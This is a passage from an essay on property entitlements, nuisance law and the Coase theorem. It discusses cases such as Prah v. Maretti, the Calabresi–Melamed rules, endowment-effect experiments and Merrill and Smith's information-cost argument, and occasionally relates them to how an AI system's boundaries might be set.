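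His treatment of noise depends heavily on that earlier judgment. Suppose an airport sends a certain level of noise across empty land, and a developer later builds houses there. Rothbard holds that the airport has homesteaded a right to make that much noise, and that the residents can object only if it gets louder. If the houses were there first, the airport would be the aggressor, even though the same sound waves would enter the same homes. Rothbard therefore thinks that the court decided *Sturges v. Bridgman* wrongly and that the doctor should have put up with the pounding. To identify the aggressor, he needs to know who was there first as well as whether the sound crossed a boundary, and he has to believe that being first confers a right.

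Patrick Gunning, another economist, pressed this point against Cordato in *Roy Cordato's "Austrian" Critique of Coase on Social Cost* (Gunning 2000). In his example, trains have long thrown off sparks beside a farm without affecting the crops, until an unprecedented drought makes the crops catch fire. Under Cordato's rule the railway becomes an invader, although it is running its trains as it always has. Gunning argues that the drought has made the right to control the sparks valuable, and he sees no reason to assume that this right should automatically go to the landowner. Giving it to the farmer helps the farmer plan but makes the railway's plans less secure.

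Cordato replies that a right to control one's actions always reduces to a right to control physical things. The railway may use its own trains as it likes, but it may not use the farmer's crops as a place to deposit its sparks. This answer is consistent and gives courts a usable rule, but it assumes that the farmer's ownership should include freedom from sparks, which was the point in dispute.

### When nothing crosses

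A rule against physical invasion seems to easily settle the garden case and the dispute between the Miami Beach hotels. A shadow is an absence of light, so nothing passes from the tower onto the beach next door, and the tower's owner has not invaded anything.

The details of the Florida case complicate that answer. The Fontainebleau was about a year older than its neighbour, the Eden Roc. It planned a new tower 160 feet high and 416 feet long, twenty feet from the boundary. The Eden Roc claimed that the tower's shadow would make its beach unfit for guests. It also alleged that the Fontainebleau's president had chosen that side of the property out of ill will towards the Eden Roc's president. The District Court of Appeal of Florida held that neighbours have no claim over light blocked by a building with a useful purpose, even if the owner put it up partly for spite. The Eden Roc had persuaded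 the city to pass a "Shadow Ordinance", but a court had already held it invalid.

These judges reached the same result as the physical-invasion test, but they asked whether the Eden Roc had a legal right to the light, rather than whether anything had crossed its boundary. American courts had rejected the English doctrine of ancient lights, under which long use of light could create such a right. A judge who accepted that doctrine could have agreed with every physical fact and still stopped the tower if the Eden Roc had enjoyed the light for long enough.

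Wisconsin's highest court later took a different approach to light. Glenn Prah had built the first house in a new subdivision and heated it with solar collectors on the roof. Richard Maretti bought the lot just south of it and planned a house that would shade the collectors. Prah asked him to move the planned house several feet, but they could not agree. Maretti's plans complied with local ordinances and deed restrictions, and the city's planning commission had approved them. The trial court ruled that Prah had no claim. Abrahamson (1982), writing for the majority in *Prah v. Maretti*, reversed that decision and held that blocking sunlight could be a nuisance if it was unreasonable.

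Abrahamson explained that Wisconsin had earlier refused to protect light for three policy reasons. Courts strongly protected owners' freedom to use their land, treated sunlight as a pleasure or a source of illumination that lamps could replace, and wanted towns to grow quickly. She thought these reasons reflected obsolete conditions and priorities, especially since a house could now run on sunlight. The decision left open whether Prah should win and sent the case back for a court to weigh his loss against the usefulness of what Maretti was doing.

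The opinion relies on a definition of nuisance as a "nontrespassory invasion" of someone's interest in using and enjoying land. Under this definition, nothing has to enter the land for an invasion to occur. A lawyer who has already recognized an interest in sunlight can say that a shadow invades it, whereas Rothbard would say that no invasion had occurred. They agree about where the shadow falls but disagree about what rights the owner has.

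Legislators have since made the assignment of rights more definite. Under the Wisconsin Statutes, a structure or plant is a private nuisance if it goes up after a neighbour has installed a solar energy system and interferes with how that system works. The rule is simple enough for a builder to follow. This provision protects the solar panels on a roof but not a bed of tomatoes.

### When the crossing is harmless

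The physical test also has the opposite problem, because things cross property lines all the time. The economist David Friedman objected that, taken literally, Rothbard's kind of libertarianism would forbid him to turn on a lamp without permission from every landowner who could see it, since the light would trespass on their land. In a similar real case, Arthur Firstenberg sued a neighbour for more than $1 million over radiation from her wireless router, dimmer switches and other devices.

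Rothbard had anticipated the problem in his discussion of radio waves. They pass through everyone's property, but he argued that they do not interfere with anyone's possession, use or enjoyment of it, so he did not count them as invasions unless someone proved beyond reasonable doubt that they did harm. He did count smoke and bad smells as invasions in themselves, because people can see or smell them. He counted noise only if it was excessive, and admitted that this concept was vague.

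*Nanoaggressions* (2015), an article by the economist Robert Murphy for the libertarian publisher FEE, defends Rothbard's answer. That answer deals with radio, but it does not handle Friedman's lamp as easily, because Friedman's complaint concerns neighbours who can see the light. If visible smoke is an invasion because the owner's senses detect it, a theorist needs some further reason to permit a visible lamp, presumably that a faint light does not spoil anyone's enjoyment of their land. The theorist then has to say how much light is too much, and for whom. Firstenberg evidently thought that his neighbour's router interfered with his use of his home. A theorist who holds, like Rothbard and Cordato, that costs are purely subjective is poorly placed to tell him he is mistaken about his own enjoyment.

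Murphy also argues that even if courts did give everyone an absolute right against photons, people would bargain their way to a sensible result. Housing developers, for example, could put the rules into the contracts that buyers sign, much as homeowners' associations limit loud music at two in the morning. Such contracts probably would settle many disputes, and that is a good reason to write them. But they would work by assigning the rights in advance, so they don't show that we can identify the wrongdoer from the crossings alone.

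A post on Econlib, an economics website, argues that Rothbard's 1982 article in practice gave up his earlier strict position on pollution. He kept an absolute right against it but set demanding conditions for bringing a case. This seems a fair description of the effect, at least for invisible pollutants. Rothbard accepts that, under these conditions, an injured person must bear the injury without complaint if nobody can prove which emitter caused it.

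Rothbard's account of radio raises a further problem for the shadow case, though he does not draw the connection. He says that the first broadcaster to transmit on a frequency owns the wave as far as it travels, even over other people's land, and that a landowner who disrupts the transmission violates the broadcaster's property. If the landowner disrupts it by putting up a steel tower that casts a radio shadow, nothing has crossed the broadcaster's boundary. The physical test therefore favours the landowner, but the homesteading rule seems to favour the broadcaster. If someone can homestead a wave that crosses another person's land, it is unclear why a hotel that was the first to use the afternoon sun for its guests could not homestead that sunlight.

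### What someone has and what surrounds it

Followers of Immanuel Kant have a more careful reply to Coase, which does not depend on anything physically crossing a boundary. Ernest Weinrib, in *The Idea of Private Law* (1995), treats a private wrong as a relation between two people, in which the defendant's duty corresponds to a right the plaintiff already has. Arthur Ripstein develops this idea in *Private Wrongs* (2016). In his account, people pursue their purposes with certain means, chiefly their bodies and property, and one person wrongs another by using the other's means without permission or by wrongfully damaging them. Changing the surroundings in which the other person uses those means is not in itself a wrong, even if this makes them much less useful.

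On this view, Coase goes wrong at the start by describing every conflict as two activities competing for a resource. When a man attacks a passer-by with a knife, her body is hers, so the two are not rival users of it, and what he would lose by leaving her alone is irrelevant. Coase is right that even the attacker loses something by holding back, but that loss gives him no claim. This view answers Simpson's worry about women on the streets at night better than a comparison of losses could, and it explains why most people find that comparison offensive.

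The same distinction covers many possessions. Taking a neighbour's bicycle uses what belongs to the neighbour, while buying the last bicycle in the shop only changes what the neighbour can do. The distinction also explains Rothbard's razor-blade example without relying on physical contact. In the garden example, the neighbour still has her soil and plants after the homeowner builds the wall. If light from across the fence is only part of her surroundings, the homeowner has not wronged her.

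But whether the light is only part of the surroundings depends on what the neighbour owns. A new office block can infringe an English owner's acquired right to light, but a Florida hotel with the same windows has no such right. A judge can use the distinction between means and surroundings to decide what follows from an entitlement, but needs another source to decide whether the entitlement exists. Kant himself held that people have a right to their own bodies from birth but must acquire rights to all other means. He also held that rights to external things remain provisional until public institutions exist to settle and enforce them. So on his theory, people cannot conclusively settle the boundaries of a plot of land by themselves.

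The Kantian account gives a much more complete answer about a knife attack than about smoke from a neighbour's fire, even though both affect the victim's body. The knife plainly damages what is the victim's, while the smoke alters the surroundings first and then enters the victim's lungs. If any amount of smoke counts as a wrong, nobody may light a fire near anyone else, and if only a harmful or unreasonable amount counts, someone has to set the limit. The Kantian account can leave such limits to courts and legislatures, so this difficulty does not defeat it.

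Weston (1994), in *The Metaphysics of Modern Tort Theory*, groups Weinrib with Epstein as moral theorists of tort law, the law of injuries between private persons. She argues that their theories and the economic theories they oppose share a picture of social relations centred on "force and separateness". Her claim is broader than the objection needs, but the picture of separate people who come into contact by force does fit assault much better than it fits two neighbours who depend on the same sunlight.

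### The receptionist's pens

If so many careful writers brought assumptions about rights into their accounts of causation, ordinary people may too. In an experiment reported in *Causal judgment and moral judgment*, Knobe and Fraser (2008) asked participants to consider a receptionist who keeps pens on her desk. Administrative assistants may take them but professors may not, and the receptionist has repeatedly reminded the professors of this. One morning an assistant and a Professor Smith each take a pen. Later that day the receptionist needs to write down an important message and finds no pens left.

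The participants rated how far they agreed that each person had caused the problem, and they agreed much more strongly about Professor Smith than about the assistant. Yet the two had done the same thing at about the same time, and the receptionist would presumably have had a pen if either had refrained. The only relevant difference in the story is the department's rule. Knobe and Fraser concluded that moral judgments can influence judgments about causes, as well as the other way round.

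The result fits Perry's suspicion of Epstein. The rule about who may take pens shapes whom readers see as the cause of the shortage, even though they may feel that they are simply observing it. Readers would probably blame an assistant instead if the assistant took a pen from a desk reserved for professors, though this is a prediction rather than a reported finding.

Researchers disagree about why the effect occurs. Knobe distinguishes two explanations in *Person as scientist, person as moralist*. People's capacity to judge causes might not involve morality, and something else, such as the conventions of conversation, might interfere with their answers. Or moral considerations might be part of how the capacity works, which is the view Knobe favours. One proposal of the second kind is that people judge causes by imagining how things could have gone differently, and that when someone breaks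 a rule, the alternative in which they followed it comes to mind more readily. It is easier to imagine the professor leaving the pen alone than the assistant doing so.

*Two types of typicality*, a later paper, revisits the pen case and offers a rival account. On this account, when people say an agent caused something, they typically mean something closer to "is responsible for it" than to the descriptive sense philosophers have in mind. If so, the participants were sensibly answering a question about responsibility. The paper also makes different predictions about statistical norms, that is, about whether it matters how usual a person's behaviour is.

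The result may also depend on wording. The participants rated sentences of the form "Professor Smith caused the problem". They might have treated the professor and the assistant alike if the sentences had said that each of them took a pen, or that each helped to empty the desk. If so, the effect would not extend to judgments expressed with more specific verbs, which would help Epstein's position somewhat, because he preferred the verb "hit".

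None of these explanations shows that causation itself depends on norms. Wright's distinction can still account for the result, since both pen-takers were causes of the shortage and the participants picked out the one they held responsible. Philosophers who think causation is purely descriptive can therefore accept the experiment in full. Who is right makes little difference to a conflict like the one in the garden. If "the cause" means the responsible party, people need a norm to find it, and if it means any contributing factor, then the wall, the position of the vegetable bed and the afternoon sun all qualify. Knobe and Fraser gave their participants a clear rule about the pens, but the homeowner and the neighbour disagree about which rule applies to them.

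## Who should hold the entitlement, and does it move afterwards? Theory and evidence, 1972 to 1999

If nobody can tell from causes alone which neighbour must yield, someone has to decide on other grounds. Calabresi and Melamed (1972), in *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability*, call this decision the first issue that any legal system must face. They argue that if the state does not decide, whoever is stronger or shrewder wins. They also separate the question of who holds an entitlement from the question of how the state protects it, though people often decide both together.

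### Choosing the holder

Calabresi and Melamed group the reasons for favouring one party under economic efficiency, distribution and "other justice reasons". Their examples involve Taney, who makes noise or smoke, and his neighbour Marshall, who wants him to stop.

For efficiency, Calabresi and Melamed would place the cost of a conflict on whoever can avoid it most cheaply. Courts often don't know who that is, and Calabresi and Melamed would then place the cost on the party who can more easily correct a mistake by trading. Suppose a factory could easily buy out the residents around it, but the residents could not raise money to pay the factory because each would leave it to the others. An unsure court should then give the residents the right to clean air. If that is a mistake, the factory will buy the right from them, whereas a mistake in the factory's favour would last.

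Distribution matters because entitlements are a form of wealth. If a society gave everyone the same amount of money but let people make noise, noisy people would be richer than hermits who love silence. This effect on wealth also qualifies Coase's claim that costless bargaining would lead to the same use of resources whoever held the right. How much Marshall will pay for silence depends on how rich he is, and he is poorer if he has to buy silence than if he already owns it. The final amount of noise could therefore depend on who starts with the right, even if bargaining cost nothing. Either outcome would be efficient relative to its own starting distribution of wealth.

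To test whether justice gives any further reason for favouring one party, Calabresi and Melamed imagine that Taney and Marshall can bargain freely and that nobody knows anything about them except that one likes noise and the other likes silence. Calling people who love silence worthier would only restate the preference. One could also argue that society already forbids beating people up for pleasure, so forbidding noise made for pleasure would be consistent. They trace this second reason back to efficiency, because similar rules are easier to obey. They concede that their scheme is partly circular, since they defined distribution to cover every reason other than efficiency for favouring one party.

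The framework therefore gives a decision-maker a list of reasons but does not rank them. For example, a developer who used it to set boundaries for an AI system would still have to decide how much output to give up for greater equality.

### Choosing the protection

The state can protect an entitlement in three ways. Under a property rule, anyone who wants the entitlement must buy it from the holder at a price the holder accepts. Under a liability rule, anyone may override it by paying a price that a court or another public body sets. If the entitlement is inalienable, the holder may not sell it, at least in some circumstances. The same house can have all three protections. If Taney owns the house, he may refuse any private buyer, the government may take it and pay him its assessed value, and a sale he makes while drunk is void.

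Calabresi and Melamed show why liability rules are needed with the example of Guidacres, a tract of land that 1,000 people own in equal parcels. Each owner values a parcel at $8,000, so the whole tract is worth $8 million to them. The 100,000 citizens of a neighbouring town would pay an average of $100 each, or $10 million in total, to turn it into a park. Everyone could gain from a sale, but it may never happen. Each owner has a reason to hold out for a share of the extra $2 million, and each citizen has a reason to claim not to want a park and let others pay. If a liability rule lets the town take the land at an assessed price and tax the citizens for it, the park gets built.

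The assessor may set the wrong price, though. An owner who asks $12,000 when identical parcels have sold for $10,000 might be bluffing or might value the land that much, and the assessor has no good way to tell. Calabresi and Melamed accept that compulsory purchase will overpay some owners and underpay others.

Either the polluter or the neighbour can hold the entitlement, and either a property rule or a liability rule can protect it, which makes four possible rules. The last column applies each one to the wall and the tomatoes.

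| Rule | Holder | Protection | Polluter and neighbour | The garden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Neighbour | Property rule | The polluter must stop unless the neighbour agrees | The neighbour can veto the wall |
| 2 | Neighbour | Liability rule | The polluter may continue but must pay damages | The homeowner may build and must pay for the lost sun |
| 3 | Polluter | Property rule | The polluter may continue unless the neighbour buys an agreement to stop | The homeowner may build unless the neighbour pays enough |
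| 4 | Polluter | Liability rule | The neighbour may stop the pollution but must compensate the polluter | The neighbour can stop the wall by paying for the lost bedroom |

The confectioner in *Sturges v. Bridgman* lost under rule 1. The owner of the London office block had to pay under rule 2, and the Miami Beach hotel could build under rule 3. Legal writers had discussed these three rules but overlooked the fourth, which Calabresi and Melamed found through a gap in their own scheme. They illustrate it with a factory that burns cheap coal, pollutes a wealthy district, employs poor workers and sells mainly to poor customers. An injunction or a large damages award could put the workers out of a job. If the factory may pollute freely, the homeowners may fail to organize and pay for better coal even when cleaner air is worth more to them than the coal would cost. Under rule 4, the homeowners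 can compel the factory to switch at their own expense. Courts rarely impose this rule because they would have to divide the bill among many homeowners, but legislatures can do something similar.

Economists and lawyers still disagree about when each protection works best. According to *Optional Law in Property*, many later articles contend that Calabresi and Melamed were wrong to think property rules more efficient when bargaining is easy. Several property scholars reply that the examples in those articles are not really about property law, and that property rules should be the default in property law.

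### What "never cross a boundary" leaves out

In Calabresi and Melamed's scheme, applied to AI, a developer who gives a system the common instruction never to cross someone's boundary without consent has chosen a property rule. Taken literally, "never cross a boundary" would make the entitlement inalienable, and the system could not assist in surgery even on a willing patient. Neither instruction allows the system to cross without consent and pay compensation, as a liability rule would. People who agreed that the neighbour owned the sunlight could therefore still disagree about whether the homeowner's system should leave the wall unbuilt or build it and compensate the neighbour.

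A strict property rule would also forbid much ordinary activity. Calabresi and Melamed point out that if people had a property entitlement not to be injured by accident, anyone doing something risky would first have to negotiate with everyone who might get hurt. Drivers cannot do this, and neither could an AI system that drove a car or ran a chemical plant. The law usually lets people impose such risks and makes them pay for at least some of the injuries.

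The same article also contains a good argument for the stricter rule. Calabresi and Melamed ask why the state punishes thieves when it could charge them the value of what they took. They answer that an official price only approximates what a thing is worth to its owner, so a thief's willingness to pay it does not prove that the thief values the thing more. The thief, unlike the driver, also knew whose property it was and could have made an offer. They think the argument applies even more strongly to people's bodies. The worry would be more serious with an AI system that had a large budget, because it could afford to pay the official price for a very large number of crossings. A property rule for knives and a liability rule for small risks both seem sensible, but whoever writes the system's instructions has to decide where one stops applying and the other starts.

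### Students who bargained over money

A poor first assignment of the entitlement would do little lasting damage if people routinely traded to correct it. Elizabeth Hoffman, an economist, and Matthew Spitzer, a legal scholar, began testing whether people do so in 1982, using student subjects. *The Coase Theorem*, a literature survey by Medema and Zerbe (1998), describes the design of that study and its successors and pools their results.

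In the simplest version, two students see a list of outcomes with different payoffs for each of them. One might pay $5 to A and nothing to B, another $4 to each, and a third nothing to A and $5 to B. The experimenters make one student the "controller", who may pick any outcome without the other's agreement. If A is the controller and acts alone, A takes the $5. But the second outcome pays $8 in total, so B can gain by offering A more than $1 to choose it. In more than 500 experiments of this kind, the students reached the outcome with the largest total 92 percent of the time. The rate was 94 percent when they knew each other's payoffs and 90 percent when they did not. Groups of ten and twenty reached it 98 percent of the time.

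Most controllers in the early experiments split the money almost equally, although they could have insisted on at least what they could have got by acting alone. One explanation was that students who became controllers by a coin flip did not feel entitled to the advantage. When later experimenters made students win the position in a game, or explained it more fully, many more used it to get a larger share, and about 90 percent of the bargains were still efficient. The experiments gave good evidence that people will trade a right, and some evidence that they care how its holder got it.

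The legal scholar Mark Kelman objected that people may refuse to sell a right when selling it would offend their dignity. In response, Hoffman, Spitzer and Don Coursey ran an experiment in which one student, the victim, might have to hold an ounce of foul-tasting liquid in their mouth for twenty seconds. The other, the "polluter", would get $20 if the victim did so and nothing otherwise, while the victim would get $10 either way. The efficient outcome was for the victim to taste the liquid. This happened in all 22 trials when the polluters were in control. When the victims were in control, 16 of 18 sold their right to refuse, and those who sold ended up with $19.06 on average.

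In 1986 Hoffman and Spitzer concluded that judges should presume parties will bargain to an efficient result, and so should prefer injunctions to damages. This would support property rules for boundaries. Medema and Zerbe think the conclusion goes much too far, because we can learn little about residents with emphysema or neighbours who sleep lightly from students with a few dollars at stake. They also point out that the experimenters fixed what each outcome paid, so the experiments could not easily show whether holding a right changes how much someone values it.

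### The endowment effect

Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler (1990), in *Experimental Tests of the Endowment Effect and the Coase Theorem*, tested whether an entitlement moves after it is assigned. The endowment effect is people's tendency to value something more once they own it. In the first experiment, 44 Cornell students traded tokens that the experimenter would redeem for a stated sum that differed from student to student. Each student marked the prices at which they would buy or sell, and the experimenters worked out the price at which supply met demand. Over three rounds, theory predicted 33 trades, and the students made 33.

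The experimenters then gave every other student a coffee mug that sold for $6 at the university bookstore, and ran four more rounds, one of which would count, under almost the same rules. Because they had handed out the mugs without regard to who liked them, about half of the mugs, or 11, should have changed hands in each round. The actual numbers were 4, 1, 2 and 2. The median seller wanted $5.25, while the median buyer offered between $2.25 and $2.75. The gap did not narrow with practice. Ballpoint pens traded somewhat more, at 41 percent of the predicted volume compared with 20 percent for mugs.

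The same students had just traded tokens without difficulty, so the cost of trading could not explain why they kept their mugs. Two further experiments suggested that the reluctance to trade came mostly from the sellers. Kahneman and colleagues added a group of "choosers", who decided at each price whether they preferred a mug or the cash. Sellers and choosers faced the same options, since both would go home with either a mug or money. But in the first of these experiments, the median seller valued the mug at $7.12 and the median chooser at $3.12, close to the median buyer's $2.87.

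Their most direct test of the Coase theorem used face-to-face bargaining. In each of 35 pairs of students, the winner of a simple game received a large Swiss chocolate bar. The loser received a ticket worth $3 to the loser and $5 to the winner, and 29 of the 35 losers sold it to the winner, which gave them cash to buy the chocolate. The pairs then had as long as they liked to bargain over the bar. Only seven bars changed hands, compared with the 17 or 18 or so expected if ownership had made no difference.

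These results count against the prediction that a right ends up in the same place whoever gets it first. They don't show that the students bargained badly, because someone who values a mug at $7 after receiving it makes no mistake by turning down $3.

The garden example shows why this matters for assigning boundaries. Suppose the extra storey is worth $3,000 to the homeowner, and the neighbour would pay at most $2,000 for the right to keep her sunlight but would want $5,000 to give that right up if she already had it. If she holds the right, the homeowner won't pay $5,000 and the storey isn't built. If the homeowner holds it, her $2,000 offer is too low and the storey is built. The right isn't traded in either case, and a judge who later asked which party valued it more could find that the existing holder did. Coase's advice to put the right where it produces the most value would then give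 no definite answer, because that value depends on who already holds the right.

Later work has upheld the basic gap between buying and selling prices but left its cause uncertain. Charles Plott and Kathryn Zeiler argued in 2005 that the gap arose because subjects misunderstood the task, and that it disappeared with better instructions and practice. FORRT's *The Willingness to Pay–Willingness to Accept Gap, the "Endowment Effect," Subject Misconceptions*, an entry in an atlas of replications, records one failed attempt to reproduce their result, by Fehr and colleagues in 2015, in which the gap for mugs persisted.

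Chapman, Dean and colleagues (2023), in *Willingness to Accept, Willingness to Pay, and Loss Aversion*, found the gap again in surveys of 4,000 American adults, who stated prices for lotteries with real money at stake. Kahneman and colleagues had explained the gap by loss aversion, the tendency to weigh losses more heavily than gains, but the surveys showed little sign that the two were related. Some psychologists suggest instead that the gap arises because buyers and sellers both want to avoid a bad deal relative to what they think the market price is. List (2020), in *Experimental tests of the endowment effect and the Coase theorem*, reviews the 1990 article and the research that followed it, and reports evidence for some of the article's conclusions and against others.

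Chapman and colleagues also found that a person's buying price and selling price were at best weakly correlated. If the same is true of sunlight and quiet, data on what people would pay for them would be of little use to an AI system in predicting what people would accept to give them up.

Kahneman and colleagues did not expect the effect in shopkeepers, who sell their stock without regret, or in anyone selling something they can easily replace. The effect should be strongest for things people own to use and cannot easily replace. Medema and Zerbe give a nice view and clean air as examples. A property company that treats rights to light as a project cost may trade them much as the students traded tokens.

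### Bonuses for workers or employers

In the 1980s, the state of Illinois ran an experiment to find out whether cash bonuses would shorten unemployment. The experiment also happened to test the initial assignment of an entitlement outside the laboratory. In one group, an unemployed person who found work quickly enough received the bonus. In another, the employer who hired the person received it.

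Donohue (1989), in *Diverting the Coasean River*, saw that under the Coase theorem it should not matter who received the bonus if bargaining were easy. A worker due the bonus could accept slightly lower pay to get hired, and an employer due the bonus could offer slightly higher pay. Workers in both groups should then find work at the same rate and end up with the same total of wages and bonus.

Medema and Zerbe report that the state paid about five times as many bonuses in the group where workers were offered the bonus as in the group where employers were, and that the worker group improved more in finding jobs. Wages did not differ significantly between the two groups, so workers who received bonuses seem to have kept them. Donohue thought that many workers did not realize they could bargain over the money, or believed that it properly belonged to whoever the state had named.

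The legal scholars Robert Ellickson and James Lindgren replied that Donohue had underestimated how much trouble it was to claim a bonus. Claiming took several steps, and more for employers than for workers, so it was not surprising that employers often did not bother. This probably explains much of the difference in how many bonuses the state paid to each group. It explains the wages less well, although Lindgren argued that stigma and rigid pay practices would also have discouraged bargaining. Both sides agree that the money mostly stayed with the party the state had chosen, but differ over whether ignorance or inconvenience kept it there.

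A negotiation experiment by Stewart Schwab, another legal scholar, produced a different result. Graduate students played a union and a company negotiating a contract over wages, holidays and whether the company could move work to a non-union plant. Schwab told some of them that the company could move the work unless the contract forbade it, and told others the reverse. Only about 65 percent of the 108 contracts dealt with the plant efficiently, but the starting rule had no significant effect on which clause the students wrote. One difference from the Illinois experiment is that Schwab's subjects had to discuss the right before they could finish, while an unemployed person at a job interview had to think of raising the bonus.

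### Neighbours after a lawsuit

In nuisance cases, the parties know the right exists, since they have just been to court over it. Farnsworth (1999), in *Do Parties to Nuisance Cases Bargain After Judgment?*, interviewed lawyers from twenty cases in which judges had granted or refused an injunction. Either ruling gives one side an entitlement that the other can get only by buying it. The parties did not bargain after judgment in any of the twenty cases, and the lawyers said there would have been no bargaining if the other side had won. They attributed this to bitterness between the parties and a reluctance to treat the right as something one could sell.

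Farnsworth acknowledges that the sample was modest and that the lawyers were guessing about what would have happened after a different ruling. The judges might also have given every right to the party who valued it more, leaving nothing to trade. Medema and Zerbe cite a finding that roughly 90 percent of lawsuits settle before trial, so the twenty pairs of neighbours came from the small minority who had already failed to agree. The interviews are therefore weak evidence of how often neighbours in general trade rights. They are more informative about disputes that a court has to decide, because those are the ones in which the entitlement is least likely to move afterwards.

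### Straying cattle in California

Ellickson's fieldwork in Shasta County, in rural northern California, tested Coase's story of the farmer and the cattle-raiser on real farmers and cattle owners. Parts of the county were "open range", where a cattle owner was usually not liable for damage by animals that accidentally strayed onto a neighbour's land. In "closed range" the owner was strictly liable. According to Medema and Zerbe, the Coase theorem implies that farmers would put up the fences in open range and cattle owners would in closed range.

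In practice the cattle owner almost always built the fence. Most people knew little about the law and ignored the parts that conflicted with their own views. Cattle owners and their neighbours agreed that someone whose animals do damage ought to prevent it, and they settled disputes on that basis. As Coase had predicted, the result did not vary with the law, but this was because neighbours followed their own rule about who was responsible, not because they traded legal rights. If an AI system had advised an open-range cattle owner by reading the statute, it would have told the owner to do nothing, which the neighbours would have thought wrong.

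Kenneth Vogel's study of nineteenth-century California suggests the opposite. When the state joined the Union in 1850, its laws favoured ranchers, who did not have to pay for trampled crops. Over the next forty years the legislature passed at least 150 laws that shifted the burden onto them. Farm output, especially of wheat, grew enormously, and Vogel's statistical analysis linked part of the growth to the new laws. He thought that the old rule had been hard to bargain around. A farmer had to pay every rancher whose herd might wander in, and if he missed the one whose cattle came, all the other payments were wasted. A liable rancher had to deal only with the farms in the cattle's path. Calabresi and Melamed wanted courts to look for this kind of difference in bargaining costs. Medema and Zerbe consider it too early to draw broad conclusions from a period when so much of the law was changing.

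Vogel and Ellickson could both be right, because they studied different things. Vogel measured how farming grew across a state as newcomers decided where to plant, while Ellickson talked to people who expected to be neighbors for years. A settled community can have a shared view of who should give way, but a new kind of conflict may arise before people have formed one.

### When a first assignment lasts

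The laboratory studies disagree less than they seem to. In Hoffman and Spitzer's experiments, as in the token markets, people traded rights that were worth a known sum of money to them. Kahneman and colleagues found that much of this trade disappeared when people owned things they might want to keep. Outside the laboratory, the Illinois workers and Farnsworth's litigants mostly kept what the state had assigned them. The main evidence that a legal assignment can be unimportant comes from Schwab's negotiators, who had to discuss it anyway, and from Shasta County, where people had already settled the matter among themselves.

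None of these studies randomly assigned a valuable, lasting right between real neighbours and then tracked whether it changed hands, so estimates of how often such rights move are uncertain. Still, a developer should probably expect most boundaries around homes and bodies to stay where an AI system first puts them. Personal AI agents that make bargaining easier might help the citizens who want Guidacres as a park, but they would not make a neighbour more willing to sell her sunlight. Rights that companies hold only for their money value are more likely to move, so mistakes in assigning them should be easier to correct.

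## The case for simple boundaries when information is costly, 1994 to 2011

Coase thought that because bargaining is costly, courts should compare what the competing activities are worth. Two American property scholars, Thomas Merrill and Henry Smith, agree that bargaining is costly but reach almost the opposite conclusion, because comparing activities and telling everyone the result are costly too. They think the law does better to draw a rough line around a thing, let its owner decide what happens inside, and make adjustments only where the line works badly. This is probably the best reply to the objection to AI boundaries, because it accepts Coase's point about costs and still gives a reason to rely on simple lines.

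### What a stranger has to know

Coase's examples involve two parties, such as a doctor and a confectioner, who can each find out what the other is doing. In *What Happened to Property in Law and Economics?* (2001), Merrill and Smith object that most people who must respect a piece of property don't know who owns it. Lawyers call a right "in rem" if it binds everyone, as ownership of a house does, and "in personam" if it binds only particular people, as a contract does. People's rights over their own bodies are also in rem.

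A stranger at a garden fence needs to know only that the garden belongs to someone else. She can keep out without knowing who owns it, whether it is mortgaged, or what grows there, and the same rule applies at the next garden.

A judge who assigned rights use by use would need to know much more. In the dispute over the wall, the judge would have to find out what the bedroom and the tomatoes were worth, whether the homeowner could build elsewhere on the plot, and whether the neighbour could move the vegetable bed. The ruling would cover only conflicts between bedrooms and tomatoes. If ten households each had twenty possible activities, 18,000 pairs of activities in different households might conflict, while a stranger who relied on boundaries would have only ten plots to recognise.

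Coase preferred to think about property one use at a time. In 1959 he wrote that it would be simpler to discuss what people may do with a gun than to ask who owns the airspace they shoot through. Merrill and Smith (2011), in *Making Coasean Property More Coasean*, reply that the information costs would be "staggering" if every property right came with its own list of permitted uses and everyone had to understand it. They conclude that messages about ordinary property have to be as simple as "keep off" or "don't touch", with markers that strangers can see, such as fences and hedges.

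A rough boundary also saves work inside the property. *The Economics of Property Law* (Smith 2017) gives the example of soil, where nutrients and moisture affect each other. If different people owned the nutrients and the moisture, the law would need rules about how each person's use affected the other's. A single owner can manage both without explaining anything to outsiders. The owner also tends to know things that officials don't. *Property and Property Rules* (Smith 2004) argues that assets differ in ways that matter economically but are costly to identify and value.

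### Adjusting the line

Merrill and Smith expect property law to need other rules besides the boundary line. For example, surveyors, firefighters and people acting out of necessity may enter land without the owner's consent. Smith calls drawing the line "exclusion" and rules about particular uses "governance". Governance is worthwhile when precision matters and few people have to learn the details. Merrill and Smith therefore expect more governance as towns grow denser and industry becomes more intense.

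Nuisance law combines the two. A release of toxic pollutants may be a nuisance wherever it happens, so courts can treat it much like trespass. The noise of industrial machinery is a nuisance only in some places or at some times, so courts have to look at the details. *Exclusion and Property Rules in the Law of Nuisance* (Smith, 2004) argues that information costs explain why courts still ask mainly who caused an invasion of whose land, despite repeated calls to balance the two sides' interests. Smith thinks even pollution cases with many victims need only small exceptions from judges, especially if legislators or regulators are likely to act.

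A builder's AI system could follow this scheme fairly easily. It would keep workers and bricks off the neighbour's land and check the local building rules, without needing to know what either household valued. This is a serious answer to the strong form of the objection, which holds that assigning boundaries well takes as much knowledge as a full account of human values. The weak form still holds, because preferring a rule that is easy to communicate is a substantive judgment, though one that people with very different values could share.

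### One owner against everyone else

Merrill and Smith go further and call the idea of reciprocal causation "utterly implausible" for rights that bind the whole world. In their example, if A has the exclusive right to a car, anyone else who wants to use it has to negotiate only with A. If everyone has a right to use the car, A has to negotiate with everyone else before driving it. The first arrangement requires far fewer negotiations, so the two aren't symmetrical.

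This is a good argument for giving the car a single owner, but it does not show that the owner should be A, since ownership by B would be just as simple. It also has little bearing on the wall, where the choice is between one neighbour and another. In their earlier article, Merrill and Smith say that if information cost nothing, it would not matter whether we saw the rancher as harming the farmer or the farmer as harming the rancher. So they claim that one answer is easier to communicate, not that the physical facts settle who must yield.

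Merrill and Smith use pollution to show how far existing law already favours the landowner. Under the third of Calabresi and Melamed's rules, a factory may pollute unless the neighbours pay it to stop. Merrill and Smith ask what would happen if a resident used a giant fan to blow the smoke back. Unless the factory could get an injunction against the fan, they say, it has no real right to pollute and is only able to get away with it. They add that it could have such a right if it held an easement, a right over someone else's land acquired by agreement or long use. The pub in *Bass v. Gregory* had something like this, since the neighbour who blocked its foul air had to reopen the well. Courts can therefore decide for the polluter, even if they start by favouring the landowner.

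### Lines that rivals can recognise

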